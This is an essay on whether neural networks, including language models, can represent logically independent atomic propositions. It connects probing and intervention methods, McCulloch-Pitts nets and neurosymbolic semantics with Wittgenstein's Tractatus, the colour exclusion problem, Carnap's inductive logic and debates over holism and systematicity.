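# Whether neural networks can represent logically independent atomic propositions

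## What would it take for a network to represent independent atomic propositions?

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. An atomic proposition is one that does not consist of other propositions joined by "and", "or", "not" or "if". Logical theories of language have often taken such atoms as their basic units, and Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) also required them to be independent, so that the truth of one implies nothing about the truth of another. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind language models, computes with long lists of numbers rather than sentences, and the same numbers represent many facts about an input. Whether a network can represent independent atoms depends partly on which of at least four senses of "independent" is meant, because a network can satisfy one sense while failing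 another.

### Truth values and cases

A connective is a word such as "and", "or" or "not" that builds a compound proposition whose truth value (true or false) depends only on the truth values of its parts. A truth table lists the compound's truth value for each combination of its parts' truth values. In the table below, P is "Greg is a nurse" and Q is "Greg is male". In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) gave P as an example of what they hoped to decode from a language model's internal numbers.

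| P: Greg is a nurse | Q: Greg is male | P and Q | P or Q | not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

Logicians call an assignment of truth values to all the atoms an interpretation, and *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) uses the term the same way. The rules for the connectives then determine the truth value of every proposition built from those atoms. If n atoms can vary freely, there are 2^n interpretations to distinguish, so two atoms give four and ten give 1,024.

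Now take a single spot on a wall, with the propositions "this spot is red" and "this spot is green". Neither contains a connective, so both look atomic. Yet no spot is red all over and green all over at once, and only three of the four cases remain. (Colours became a standard objection to the theory that language rests on independent atoms.)

### Vectors, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of simple units, often called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes on some function of the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases. A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token at every layer. Tulu-2-13b, the model that Feng and colleagues studied, has 40 layers,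 and its activation vectors have 5,120 entries each.

An activation vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the input varies. In the standard example, the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this example to work on word vectors from 2013. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the idea by describing the network's state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. Directions are a common format but not a universal one. The survey also cites models that place the days of the week around a circle.

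A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activation vectors. To read P from a vector h, it computes the weighted sum w·h + b, with the weights w and the constant b fitted to labelled examples, and outputs "nurse" if the sum is above zero. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form. The network may not rely on that information, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. A probe can even score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers compare its score with the score it gets on randomly labelled words. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers use an intervention, in which they replace or alter an activation vector, let the network finish its computation, and look at how the output changes.

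### Four senses of independence

Whether propositions are logically independent depends only on the propositions, not on any fact about texts or networks. "Nurse" and "male" are independent because every row of their truth table is consistent, while "red" and "green" are not, because the row where both are true is inconsistent.

P and Q are statistically independent if learning that P is true doesn't change the probability of Q or, in symbols, if Pr(P and Q) = Pr(P) × Pr(Q). Being male and being a nurse are not statistically independent in ordinary text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of texts describes 1,000 people, of whom 500 are men and 100 are nurses, and that 10 of the nurses are men. A person picked at random is male with probability 0.5, but a nurse picked at random is male with probability 0.1. Learning that someone is named Greg, by contrast, raises the probability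 that they are male, since nearly every Greg is a man. These correlations don't change which combinations are logically possible, and the ten male nurses show that a person can be both male and a nurse.

If two propositions are statistically independent and neither is certain or impossible, all four combinations of true and false have a probability above zero, so the propositions are also logically independent. The reverse does not hold. Being a nurse and being male, for example, are logically independent but statistically correlated. Red and green cannot be statistically independent, because if 30 per cent of spots were red and 20 per cent green, 6 per cent would have to be both, and no spot can be both.

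This matters for a network trained on text because using correlations helps it predict text. A network that kept a single number for "nurse and probably female" might predict ordinary text almost as well as one that kept the two separate, but it could not record that Greg is a male nurse. Feng and colleagues list gender bias as one of the settings where a language model's answers depart from the passage it has just processed.

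A network has representational independence for a set of propositions if it can encode any combination of their truth values and each value can be read out separately. Correlated propositions can have this independence. For example, let P mean that a person is a nurse and Q that the person is male, and let a vector of two numbers start at (0, 0). P adds (1, 0), and Q adds (−0.6, 0.8), a direction that leans away from P's, as one might expect if male nurses are rare in the training text. The four cases have different vectors: (0, 0) for neither, (1, 0) for a nurse who is not male, (−0.6, 0.8) for a man who is not a nurse, and (0.4, 0.8) for a male nurse. A weighted sum with weights (1, 0.75) gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, which are the truth values of P. Using P's own direction as the weights instead gives 0, 1, −0.6 and 0.4, so a cut-off halfway between 0 and 1 wrongly classifies the male nurse as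 not a nurse. Perpendicular directions therefore make it easier to read the values separately, but they are not required. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) sets out to reconcile a statistical notion of the information about a concept with a geometric notion of how a model encodes it.

Q is causally independent of P if changing the encoding of P does not change how the rest of the network uses Q. Suppose we add P's vector to the encoding of the man who is not a nurse, (−0.6, 0.8), to make him a nurse. If the later layers read Q with weights (0, 1.25), the score for "male" stays at 1. If they read Q along Q's own direction, the score drops from 1 to 0.4. A probe on the vectors could not distinguish these two networks, because their vectors are identical, but an intervention could.

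The best-known formal treatment is Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), which centers on causal separability. Later papers define this term in slightly different ways. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) calls two concepts separable if the output word is well defined for every combination of their values. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead requires that intervening on one concept not affect the distribution of the other. The first definition is close to logical independence, but meeting it does not guarantee meeting the second. "Nurse" and "male" satisfy the first, yet a network might still shift its score for "male" whenever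 someone alters its encoding of "nurse".

Park and colleagues also found a way to measure angles under which separable concepts are perpendicular. Lee and colleagues are wary of relying on this result, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and because the theory covers only the model's last layer.

### One unit for each proposition

Neural networks can in principle represent independent atomic propositions, as McCulloch and Pitts proved in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They made five assumptions about nerve cells: a neuron either fires or does not; it fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active; an active inhibitory input prevents it from firing; signals are significantly delayed only at the junctions between cells; and the wiring never changes. On these assumptions, a neuron's firing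 amounts to the assertion of a simple proposition, that whatever suffices to make it fire has occurred.

For Greg, the scheme needs one unit for P and another for Q, each with the value 1 for true and 0 for false. The two units are not connected, so all four patterns can occur, and each truth value can be read from a single unit. Threshold units can then compute the connectives. In the modern notation of *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025), a threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus its bias is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The paper's unit for "or" has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Changing the bias to −2 gives "and", and a single weight of −1 with no bias gives "not". The table shows each total and the resulting output.

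| P | Q | P or Q: P + Q − 1 | P and Q: P + Q − 2 | P and not Q: P − Q − 1 | not P: −P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, output 1 | 0, output 1 | −1, output 0 | −1, output 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, output 1 | −1, output 0 | 0, output 1 | −1, output 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, output 1 | −1, output 0 | −2, output 0 | 0, output 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1, output 0 | −2, output 0 | −1, output 0 | 0, output 1 |

McCulloch and Pitts proved that their nets, when they have no loops, cannot realise any proposition that is true when all its parts are false. Their neurons had thresholds above zero, so a net without loops stays inactive when its inputs are inactive. Such a net could compute "P and not Q" but not "not P" alone. A bias removes this limit because it works like an input that is always on. With biases, one can build a unit for each row of a truth table (weights of −1 and −1 with a bias of zero pick out "neither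 nurse nor male") and then use an "or" unit to join the rows in which a compound is true. This method can represent every compound of n atoms, but it may need as many as 2^n units.

A network can also encode a proposition as true when it is false. When a cold object is held to the skin for a moment and then removed, it produces a sensation of heat. McCulloch and Pitts designed a small net to model this, in which the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor has fired and then stopped. After a brief chill, the neuron's firing represents heat where there is none.

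### When a network state counts as an interpretation

The designer decides to call one unit "nurse" and another "male", so we need a way to distinguish good labels from arbitrary ones. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic, have worked on this for decades, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez have unified their methods in a definition with three parts. First, an encoding map assigns each state of the network a set of interpretations. For example, it maps the state (1, 0) to all interpretations in which P is true and Q is false, whatever they assign to other atoms. Second, a rule selects the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to. Third, an aggregation rule, usually a union or an intersection, combines the sets assigned to those states. In the simplest case, the network encodes a body of sentences if the combined set contains exactly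 the interpretations that make all the sentences true.

Under this definition, giving each atom its own unit is not enough for independence. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a network of two units, each with a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other. From any starting state, it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it encodes "P if and only if Q". Each proposition's value is easy to read, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) never last. If each unit instead has a connection of 1 to itself, a bias of −0.5 and no connection to the other, all four states are stable and the propositions are independent. Adding a connection of −1 from each unit to the other makes (1, 1) change to (0, 0), while the other three states remain stable. That network encodes "not both", which is correct for red and green but not for nurse and male, since someone can be both.

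Many classifiers are designed with a still stricter rule. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a softmax output layer as selecting the most active of its units, so that each label is true exactly when all the others are false. Labels for red and green fit this rule only if a further label covers spots of any other colour. A classifier with "nurse" and "male" among its labels could not apply both to a male nurse.

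The answer depends on which encoding maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, a network with one stable state encodes any consistent set of sentences, because one can assign that state to the interpretations that make the sentences true. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare the problem with the philosopher John Searle's remark that, on a loose enough notion of computation, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. They add that nobody has yet produced general conditions for a suitable map. Probes have the same problem, because a probe is in effect an encoding map that a researcher has fitted after the fact. If a probe were powerful enough to compute from traces of the words that Greg is a nurse, its success would reveal little about the network. Limiting probes to a weighted sum partly addresses this.

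The neurosymbolic account also covers atoms without a unit of their own. A network that gives each atom its own unit needs at least n units for n atoms, so no finite network can do this if the atoms concern an unlimited number of things. A network can instead represent atoms by patterns across several units. In one example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez, two binary units identify one of four individuals, and two more show whether each of two predicates is true of that individual. These four units cover eight atomic propositions, but any one state gives the truth values of only two. The other six are implicit in the weights and appear when the input identifies another individual. A language model can likewise hold "Greg is a nurse" in its weights, as a stored fact, or in its activation vectors, as something stated in the current text. Independence in one of these places does not guarantee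 independence in the other.

### Tests for a learned representation

In the 1943 construction, designers assigned the propositions and the wiring stayed fixed. A language model instead learns its weights from text in which "nurse" and "male" are correlated. Nobody reserves a unit for either, and training favours whatever encoding helps to predict the next token. Whether this process produces independent atoms is an empirical question. A learned representation that contains them should pass five tests.

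1. The network can encode every combination. Passages about male nurses must produce activation vectors distinct from those for the other three cases, however rare male nurses were in training. Feng and colleagues built suitable data by drawing names, countries, occupations and foods at random, with six propositions about two people in each passage. Random draws remove the correlations from the test passages, though not from what the model learned beforehand.

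2. Each proposition can be read out separately. In the invented population above, a "nurse" probe that in fact detected only sex would be right about 72 per cent of the time on an equal mix of nurses and non-nurses, and wrong about every male nurse. The rare combinations are therefore the ones to check. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the researcher may have picked the wrong atoms. Lee and colleagues recount work on a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy and probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.

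3. Properties stay bound to the right things. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." involve the same four concepts. If a network's state were nothing more than the sum of one fixed vector per concept, both passages would yield the same state, so the encoding must also record which property goes with which person.

4. Truth values combine as the connectives require. Where the network encodes P as true and Q as false, it should encode "P and Q" as false and "P or Q" as true, and it should do this without help from the probe. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes for the contents of beakers, where only one description of each beaker can be true, and the classifier simply chose the best-scoring description for each. That is a sensible way to read the state, but the exclusivity came from the classifier,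 so the readings cannot show that the network itself excludes two descriptions at once.

5. A change to one proposition spreads only where logic requires. Making "Greg is a nurse" false should make "Greg is a nurse and Greg is male" false, and leave "Greg is male" alone. Making a spot red should make "this spot is green" false, whereas making it not red should leave green open. The test is fair to nurse and male only if the text has already settled Greg's sex. If a passage never mentions it, a change of occupation is evidence, and a model whose estimate shifts is handling probabilities correctly. If the passage says outright that Greg is a man, the same shift is an error.

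## Does language have logically independent atoms?

"Greg is a nurse" is atomic in the ordinary sense because it contains no connective. It is far from being an elementary proposition in Wittgenstein's sense, and he never gave an example of one. If the sentences in a network's training text do not divide into independent atoms, a network that encodes them as partly dependent may be representing the language correctly.

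### The theory of the *Tractatus*

Wittgenstein thought that analysis reveals the hidden structure of an ordinary sentence by replacing it with a longer one that means the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) includes a rule from his 1914 notebook that turns a statement about a complex thing into a statement about each part, plus a statement of how the parts fit together. "The hammer is in England" would become "The head is in England, the handle is in England, and the head sits on the handle." The rule can't be quite right, since the head and handle of a four-pound hammer don't each weigh four pounds. Wittgenstein probably regarded it as a sketch.

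The head and the handle have parts too, so the analysis continues. In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Wittgenstein (1922) called it obvious that analysis ends in elementary propositions, which consist of names in immediate combination (remark 4.221). He probably reasoned that an unanalysed sentence gets its meaning from its analysis, so a sentence whose analysis never ended would have no meaning. He also held that each proposition has only one final analysis.

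The names at the end refer to objects without parts. A complex thing can fall apart, and if a name referred to one, whether a sentence had a sense would depend on whether some other proposition was true, namely that the parts are still together. Wittgenstein thought this would make it impossible to describe the world at all. "Greg" and "London" are therefore not names in his sense. (The argument assumes that a sentence with a sense is true or false in every possible situation. He later recognised that vague sentences are a plausible counterexample.)

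In Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, no elementary proposition can contradict another (4.211), and none follows from another (5.134). Monk (2016), in *One of the Great Intellects of His Time*, explains why the theory depends on this. Wittgenstein held that all necessity is logical necessity, and that logic belongs to language and not to the world. "It is raining or it is not raining" must be true because of how "or" and "not" work. Elementary propositions contain no such words, even after analysis, so nothing in them could make one contradict or follow from another. If one still ruled out another, that necessity would not come from logic.

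Logical independence is a very strict requirement. Suppose that a is a simple object that might not have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any elementary proposition about a would then imply "a exists", so "a exists" could not itself be elementary.

If elementary propositions are independent, n of them allow 2^n possibilities, and a list of which are true and which are false describes the world completely. Every other proposition is a truth-function of the elementary ones, meaning that their truth values determine its own. Wittgenstein wrote out all sixteen truth-functions of two elementary propositions, from the tautology, true in every row of the truth table, to the contradiction, true in none.

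He also defined probability by counting rows. The probability that a proposition r gives to a proposition s is the number of rows in which both are true divided by the number in which r is true. "P or Q" is true in three rows and P is true in two of those, so "P or Q" gives P the probability 2/3. P is true in two rows and Q is true in one of those, so two elementary propositions give each other the probability 1/2 (5.152). In the same remark he called propositions independent if they have no elementary propositions in common. When a compound proposition is involved, the probability that one independent proposition gives another can differ from 1/2. For example, P gives "Q or R" the probability 3/4.

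In a 1915 notebook entry, Wittgenstein suggested that the smallest visible patches in the visual field might be simple objects, but he soon dropped the idea. He later told the philosopher Norman Malcolm that, as a logician, he had not thought it was his job to decide which things were simple. He expected analysis to discover them.

Bertrand Russell introduced the term "logical atomism" in a 1911 lecture. His 1918 lectures, which he described as largely an explanation of ideas he had learnt from Wittgenstein, give "This is white" as an example of a statement of atomic fact. Russell did not define atoms as mutually independent, so his theory can count "This is red" and "This is green" as atomic, while Wittgenstein's cannot. He also came to accept negative and general facts as basic, as Gómez and Rubenstein note in *Logical Atomism* (2026).

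### The colour problem

"This is red" and "This is green" cannot both be true of the same point at the same time, so they are not logically independent, even though each looks as simple as a proposition can be. Wittgenstein addressed this problem in remark 6.3751 of the *Tractatus*. He claimed that the "logical structure of colour" excludes two colours at one place, so neither statement is elementary, and a full analysis would show that asserting both is an ordinary contradiction. His model was physics, where a particle cannot have two velocities at once, that is, it cannot be in two places at once.

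Frank Ramsey, who had translated the book into English, objected in a 1923 review that this only moves the problem. Even if physics can be used to analyse what we mean by "red", the analysis now rests on the fact that a particle cannot be in two places at once. That looks like a necessary feature of space, time and matter rather than a consequence of how "and" and "not" work. Monk calls the criticism devastating and credits it with bringing Wittgenstein back to philosophy. Wittgenstein already knew, however, that he had not reached a contradiction. In a 1916 notebook entry, he had remarked only that the particle case looks more like a logical impossibility than the colour case does. He was counting on further analysis to reach the contradiction.

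By 1929, Wittgenstein no longer relied on atomic propositions being logically independent. *Some Remarks on Logical Form* considers properties that come in degrees, such as length, pitch and brightness. He had earlier thought that a statement of degree could be analysed as a list of units, together with a statement that there are no others. On this analysis, a thing with two degrees of brightness has one unit of brightness, another unit, and no more.

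Degrees of brightness cannot be expressed by joining propositions that each assign one unit. Let E(b) mean that the thing E has one unit of brightness. Two units would then be "E(b) and E(b)". But repeating a proposition adds nothing to it, so this is equivalent to E(b), and two units would be the same as one. Suppose instead that the units differ, so that two units become "E(b′) and E(b″)". Then we could ask whether a thing with only one unit has b′ or b″, which is absurd, because degrees of brightness are not made up of separate items.

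Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree cannot be analysed further and that numbers must appear inside atomic propositions. He therefore also lost his explanation of colour exclusion. He had thought that red contains every degree of red and no degree of blue, so analysing the degrees would show "red and blue" to be a contradiction. The impossibility of having both exactly one and exactly two degrees of brightness was now mathematical, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, contradicts the claim that all necessity is logical.

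He now held that atomic propositions cannot contradict one another but can exclude one another. He compared a place in the visual field to a chair with room for one person. "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" exclude each other because Brown and Jones cannot both fit. The table shows how he distinguished exclusion from contradiction.

| Red here now | Green here now | "Both", with ordinary "and" | "Both", as a contradiction | Under exclusion |
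|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | no such row |
| true | false | false | false | possible |
| false | true | false | false | possible |
| false | false | false | false | possible |

In a contradiction, the truth-table row in which both propositions are true still exists, and the compound is false in that row. When two propositions exclude each other, the row is removed altogether. Wittgenstein thought logical notation was defective because it lets us write this row, and that rules of syntax should forbid it. We could state those rules only after completing the analysis of the phenomena, which he admitted nobody had done.

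In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein compared a picture of reality to a scale applied to what it measures (2.1512). In December 1929, he revised the comparison, telling members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, that we hold a whole system of propositions against reality, like all the marks on a ruler at once. If an edge lies at the mark for 5, we know without further investigation that it does not lie at the marks for 4 or 6.

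This reduces the number of possible cases. If exactly one of ten marks on a scale must be right, the ten propositions have ten possible cases, instead of the 1,024 they would have if they were independent. Two unrelated scales of ten marks each have 100 cases instead of 1,048,576. The remaining independence is between the scales, not between the individual propositions.

By 1932 Wittgenstein's doubts had gone further, and he told his students that he had confused logical analysis with chemical analysis. A substance can have a definite chemical composition that nobody has found yet. Wittgenstein had assumed the same of sentences with "some" and "all", without specifying the procedure that would reveal their composition.

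### Recoding colours as independent propositions

Some philosophers think Wittgenstein gave up on independent atomic propositions too soon. Sarah Moss, in "Solving the Color Incompatibility Problem" (2012), proposed a way to build exclusive colours out of independent propositions. A small version uses eight shades, labelled 000 to 111 in binary. Let F1, F2 and F3 be the propositions that the first, second and third digits of the spot's label are 1. Every combination of truth values for these propositions picks out exactly one shade, so they are logically independent. "The spot has shade 101" becomes "F1 and not F2 and F3", while "The spot has shade 110" becomes "F1 and F2 and not F3". These compounds logically contradict each other, since the first implies not F2 and the second implies F2. R. A. Young also argues that the colour problem can be solved, on a reading in which each atomic fact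 is one bit in a logical space and names are numerical coordinates.

The recoding works only when the number of possibilities is a power of two. If a spot must be red, green or blue and no finer distinctions exist, no set of independent propositions can describe exactly those three possibilities, because one proposition gives two cases and two give four. Splitting one colour into two shades would give four possibilities, but only if that colour has two shades.

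A deeper problem is that the labels are arbitrary. There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight labels to the eight shades. Even if we ignore differences in the order of the digits and swaps of 0 and 1 in any position, 840 different sets of three propositions remain. F1 is true of the four reddest shades under one labelling, and of two reds, a brown and a blue under another. Nothing about the colours makes one set the real atoms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every proposition has a single final analysis. The encoding maps of neurosymbolic AI have a similar weakness, because anyone free to choose the labels can easily obtain independence.

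Welty (2021), in *Incompatibility, inconsistency, and logical analysis in Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, rejects Moss's proposal partly because it relies on new interpretations of Wittgenstein's remarks about elementary propositions that Welty thinks the text cannot support. Welty returns instead to the comparison of propositions with measuring instruments.

### Carnap's state descriptions and meaning postulates

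Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, designed formal languages and chose their atomic sentences himself rather than waiting for a final analysis to reveal them. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), he defined a state description as a set that contains, for every atomic sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation, and no other sentences. Each state description corresponds to one row of a truth table and describes one way things could be, as completely as the language allows. Carnap counted a sentence as logically true if it holds in every state description.

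W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) identified a gap in this definition. If "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" are both atomic, some state description contains both. "No bachelor is married" is false in that state description, so the definition does not count it as true by virtue of meaning, although it seems to be. Carnap responded in "Meaning Postulates" (1952) by adding rules to the language, such as "If anyone is a bachelor, he is not married", and keeping only the state descriptions that satisfy them.

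The atomic sentences "Greg is a bachelor", "Greg is married" and "Greg is a nurse" have eight state descriptions. The postulate that no bachelor is married removes the two in which Greg is both. A postulate that nothing is red and green all over at once treats colours the same way, without assuming that colour has a hidden structure.

This approach gives up the idea that atoms are independent by nature, and it does not explain why red excludes green. But it is far more usable than the *Tractatus* as a method, because it needs no ultimate atoms. A researcher can list the sentences of interest and the postulates that connect them. The truth-table rows that the postulates allow are the combinations that a network should be able to encode.

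### Learning from a hundred white swans

Carnap also used state descriptions to study how evidence supports a hypothesis. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he rejected giving every state description the same weight because this makes learning from experience impossible, even though it seems the fairest way to begin if nothing is known.

Suppose there are 101 swans and one atomic sentence for each, "Swan 1 is white", "Swan 2 is white", and so on. There are 2^101 state descriptions, all with the same weight. We observe that the first hundred swans are white. Only two state descriptions fit these observations, one in which swan 101 is white and one in which it isn't. They have equal weight, so the probability that swan 101 is white is still 1/2, as it would be after any number of white swans.

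The row-counting rule of the *Tractatus* gives the same answer if each of these sentences is elementary. The report on the first hundred swans is true in two rows, and "Swan 101 is white" is true in one of them. Wittgenstein might not have objected, since he denied that we can infer one state of affairs from an entirely different one, and he called belief in a causal connection between them superstition (5.135 to 5.1361). He did allow us to take assumed laws of nature into account when we judge probabilities. But on his rule, a hundred white swans make the law "All swans are white" more probable only because they leave fewer possible exceptions, and they do not make any remaining swan more likely to be white.

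Using 1/2 as a default has another problem. In a review of John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, Ramsey (1922) remarked that giving the value 1/2 to unrelated pairs such as "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general" leads to contradictions. For example, if the probabilities that my carpet is blue, that it is red and that it is green are each 1/2 given that Napoleon was a great general, they add up to 1.5. They cannot add up to more than 1, because a carpet has at most one of these colours all over.

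Carnap preferred instead to give the same weight to each possible number of white swans, and then divide that weight equally among the state descriptions with that number. With three swans, the weights are as follows.

| State descriptions | Equal weight for each | Carnap's weight for each |
|---|---|---|
| All three white (one) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Exactly two white (three) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Exactly one white (three) | 1/8 | 1/12 |
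| None white (one) | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the first two swans are white, two state descriptions are left. Under equal weights, each has 1/8, so the third swan is white with probability 1/2. Carnap's weights assign 1/4 to the description in which the third swan is white and 1/12 to the other, so the probability is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. After a hundred white swans, Carnap's method gives a probability of 101/102 that the next is white.

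No row has disappeared, so the sentences about the swans are still logically independent, but they are no longer statistically independent. Swan 1 and swan 2 each have a probability of 1/2 of being white, but the probability that both are white is 1/3, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give. Any weighting that allows learning must have some such dependence, because if the swans were statistically independent, observing the first hundred would not change the probability for the next one. This is true even if the starting probability isn't 1/2. If each swan is white with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the next swan is still white with probability 0.9 after any number of observations.

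Logic does not determine how strong the dependence should be. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap described a family of rules with a parameter λ. For a single property, the probability that the next swan is white after s white ones out of n is (s + λ/2) / (n + λ). After the hundred white swans, this probability is 101/102 with λ = 2 and 3/4 with λ = 100. In the limit of infinite λ, it is 1/2, and the learner again ignores the evidence.

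To learn from text, a language model needs statistical dependence between logically independent propositions, such as the correlation between being a nurse and being female. Without such correlations, it could not generalise from one passage to another. It would be a mistake, though, for the model to give zero probability to a nurse being male. Carnap's weighting avoids this kind of mistake, since after a hundred white swans it still gives a probability of 1/102 that the next one is another colour. This probability shrinks as the run of white swans grows, but it never reaches zero.

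### The holist objection

Quine doubted that single sentences have meanings of their own. He argued that we never test a statement in isolation. Someone who sees a black bird on a lake has a counterexample to "All swans are white" only if they also accept that the bird is a swan, that the light is normal, and that nobody has painted it. They can keep the generalisation by giving up one of these other beliefs. If the meaning of a statement lies in the experiences that would count for or against it, a statement has no meaning apart from the body of beliefs it belongs to. This view is called semantic holism.

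Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom's inferentialism leads to a similar conclusion. It holds that the meaning of a sentence is its role in reasoning: what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. A parrot might learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red, but Brandom would deny that the parrot has the concept, because it cannot infer that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. If inferentialism is right, every meaningful sentence implies or excludes others, as colour sentences do, so language could not be built from logically independent sentences.

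Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore gave the best-known atomist reply in *Holism* (1992). If every inference a person accepts contributes to what their words mean, then two people who disagree about anything to do with swans mean different things by "swan", and it is hard to explain how they disagree about the same birds. A holist could say that only some inferences matter, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried", but that requires a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Quine rejected. Holists can also answer that communication needs only similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore replied that nobody had explained similarity of meaning without assuming that some meanings are shared.

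They also argued that inferential roles do not combine as meanings do. The meaning of a phrase must come from its words and how they are combined, because that is how we can understand new phrases. But someone may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that brown things or cows in general are. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would then be part of the phrase's role but not of either word's role.

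The objection from disagreement seems to me a serious problem for strong versions of holism, but it supports a different kind of atomism from that of the *Tractatus*.

Fodor held that a word gets its meaning from a causal connection with what it refers to, regardless of what the speaker infers. "Red" could get its meaning from red things in this way and "green" from green things, but "this is red" and "this is green" still couldn't both be true of the same point. Sentences can therefore be logically dependent even if their words get their meanings independently.

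Quine's argument about testing is also compatible with truth tables, because it concerns evidence, while a truth table lists the possible combinations of truth values. In Carnap's swan example, each observation bears on every other sentence about swans, but all combinations of truth values remain possible.

Sentences in a set can be logically independent of one another even if each has logical connections to sentences outside the set, so holism does not make every pair of sentences dependent. For example, "Greg is a nurse" implies that Greg has an occupation, and "Greg is male" rules out that Greg is a hen, but the two sentences can still be true or false in any combination. Experiments on networks need only this local independence, which is common in ordinary language.

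### Atomism about reality

The most recent defence of logical atomism, by Gómez and Rubenstein, locates the atoms in reality rather than in language. They argue that fundamental reality is logically simple. On their view, the fundamental facts may include that a particle called Sparky has negative charge, or that it occupies a certain point, but not that Sparky has either negative or positive charge, or that all electrons have negative charge.

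Gómez and Rubenstein oppose logical realism, the view that some connectives and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") belong to the basic structure of the world. They ask which ones do. "And" with "not" is enough to define "or", and "or" with "not" is enough to define "and", so choosing one pair as basic seems arbitrary. Accepting all the connectives as basic gives far more than anyone needs. Logical realism also adds redundant basic truths, because "P and Q" adds nothing to a description of the world that already includes P and Q.

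If mass and charge are different fundamental properties, then giving a particle mass produces a different fact from giving it charge. But "not not P" seems to be the same proposition as P, even though it adds two negations. Gómez and Rubenstein take this as a sign that logical words do not stand for parts of reality.

None of these arguments requires the atoms to be independent, and Gómez and Rubenstein acknowledge that independence is hard to maintain in full generality. Their example is the relation "at least as massive as". If a is at least as massive as b, and b is at least as massive as c, then a must be at least as massive as c. These three statements contain no connectives and might all describe fundamental facts, yet at least one of the eight combinations of their truth values is impossible.

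## Can a vector carry the structure of a proposition?

Even an atomic proposition has parts. "Greg helped Laura" and "Laura helped Greg" use the same three words, and either could be true without the other. If a network had one unit for each proposition, as in McCulloch and Pitts's scheme, nothing about the units would reflect that both propositions concern Greg, Laura and helping. People can understand a new sentence if they know its words and grammar, and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network could do the same.

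### The argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, networks of simple units became popular as models of the mind, under the name "connectionism". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that the mind is not a network of this kind, at least at the level where it represents the world. (Jerry Fodor later defended atomism about word meaning with Lepore. Zenon Pylyshyn was a cognitive scientist.)

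Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and more generally, anyone who can think aRb, where R is a relation between a and b, can think bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. They thought it was explained by thoughts being complex symbols. On their account, the symbols for John, loving and Mary are literally parts of the thought that John loves Mary, just as the word "Mary" is part of the written sentence. Someone who has those parts and can combine them can think both thoughts.

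A machine that writes strings of symbols on a tape and a neural network can both infer "A" from "A and B", but they do it differently. Whenever a string of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the first machine writes P. This one rule covers every conjunction, however complex its parts, so it also takes the machine from "(A or B) and (C or D)" to "A or B". In the network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Although the first label contains the second, neither node contains the other, and swapping all the labels would not change how the network runs. The network needs another connection to infer "C" from "C and D", and it could easily have one connection without the other. Likewise, a network could have a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". If minds worked like this, we would expect to meet people who could have only one of these two thoughts.

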